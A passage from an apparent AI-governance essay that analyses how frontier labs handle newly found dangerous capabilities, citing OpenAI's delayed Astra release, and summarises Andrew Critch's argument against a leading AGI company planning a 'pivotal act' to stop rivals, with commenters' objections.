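| Options | Capture | A few executives who know the secret write the choices | None directly |
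| Approval | Capture | The chief executive can make commitments before the board meets | Weak, since nobody has published who approved the pauses |
| Execution | Split | Staff can refuse, and suppliers and officials have their own rules | Weak, since the version found on 29 July was probably an oversight |

The first prediction may exaggerate the delay. On 27 June the news was bad, and somebody would have lost a test if work had stopped. Researchers who found that their model could do something astonishing would have good reason to tell their boss. The company might then move quickly through the report stage and slow down later, when it came to telling outsiders. If telling the government is voluntary, executives can also choose when to do it. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the US administration in August about its plan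 to delay Astra, and that a White House official said the company had shared this voluntarily.

Investigators could use dated records to test most of the table. They would need to know when a new capability first appeared in a test, when the chief executive and the board heard about it, and when the company first made a promise to anyone outside. If boards routinely voted before that promise, the prediction of capture at the approval stage would be wrong.

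### What planning to stop rivals does to a company

A company could also plan from the start to stop its rivals, instead of finding a capability and then deciding what to do with it. Andrew Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) argues that such a plan does harm years before anyone can carry it out. Critch objects to the idea that the first team to build a safe AGI should use it to shut down all other AGI projects by force, which for him includes sabotage and threats even if nobody gets hurt.

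Critch expects the staff of such a company to distrust neighboring institutions, which would then stop cooperating with it. As the company grew, employees would know each other less well and start to suspect that some newcomers opposed the plan. If the team obtained a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to use the technology before competitors could defend themselves. People who left would tell other companies about the plan, and those companies would become frightened and take more risks to get ahead.

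Hiring willing people excludes those who might refuse, which makes capture easier, while suspicion among staff could split the company. Pressure to use the technology shortens decision latency, but frightened rivals also shorten the company's lead. Suppose the plan cut latency from 100 days to 60 and the lead from 180 days to 90. The company would decide faster, but its margin would shrink from 80 days to 30.

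Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction and that if other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. He denies that the leading company must therefore stop those projects itself. He argues that before it had AGI, the company would probably develop other surprising capabilities, and it could show these to influential outsiders who would then support regulation. He agrees that humanity should have ways to destroy dangerous hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to be the ones planning to build them.

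One commenter on the post objected that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, because a company that worries about extinction may have no way to make the United Nations care. On this view, people who favor a pivotal act are more pessimistic than Critch about persuading governments, but they have not made the logical error he describes. Another commenter wrote that a group with less political ability needs more technical ability, and vice versa. A third questioned a premise that Critch shares with his opponents, suggesting that a leading safe project could protect people through better defenses and deterrence while other projects continued, but later acknowledged that a cautious leading project might be overtaken.

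The pessimism looks a little less justified after 2026, when new capabilities led the White House to restrict models and begin reviews. Officials still did not agree on binding rules, so Critch's alternative remains unproven too. His predictions about hiring and trust are also untested. He reasoned them out without studying any company that had adopted such a plan, and in 2022 he thought the leading laboratories had not adopted one. Anthropic's August post mentions that some of the company's senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter asking for greater coordination on the pace of AI development. People who sign such a letter may well resist an attack on a competitor, though some might change their minds if coordination failed.

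Critch's own proposal would take time. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he recommends spreading the work of changing course over many people and institutions, and concedes that this requires more coordination than a single act. A company could do much of that coordination before the capability exists, by agreeing with its board and government on who must consent to its use. If it waited until it had the capability, every week of talks would shorten its lead.
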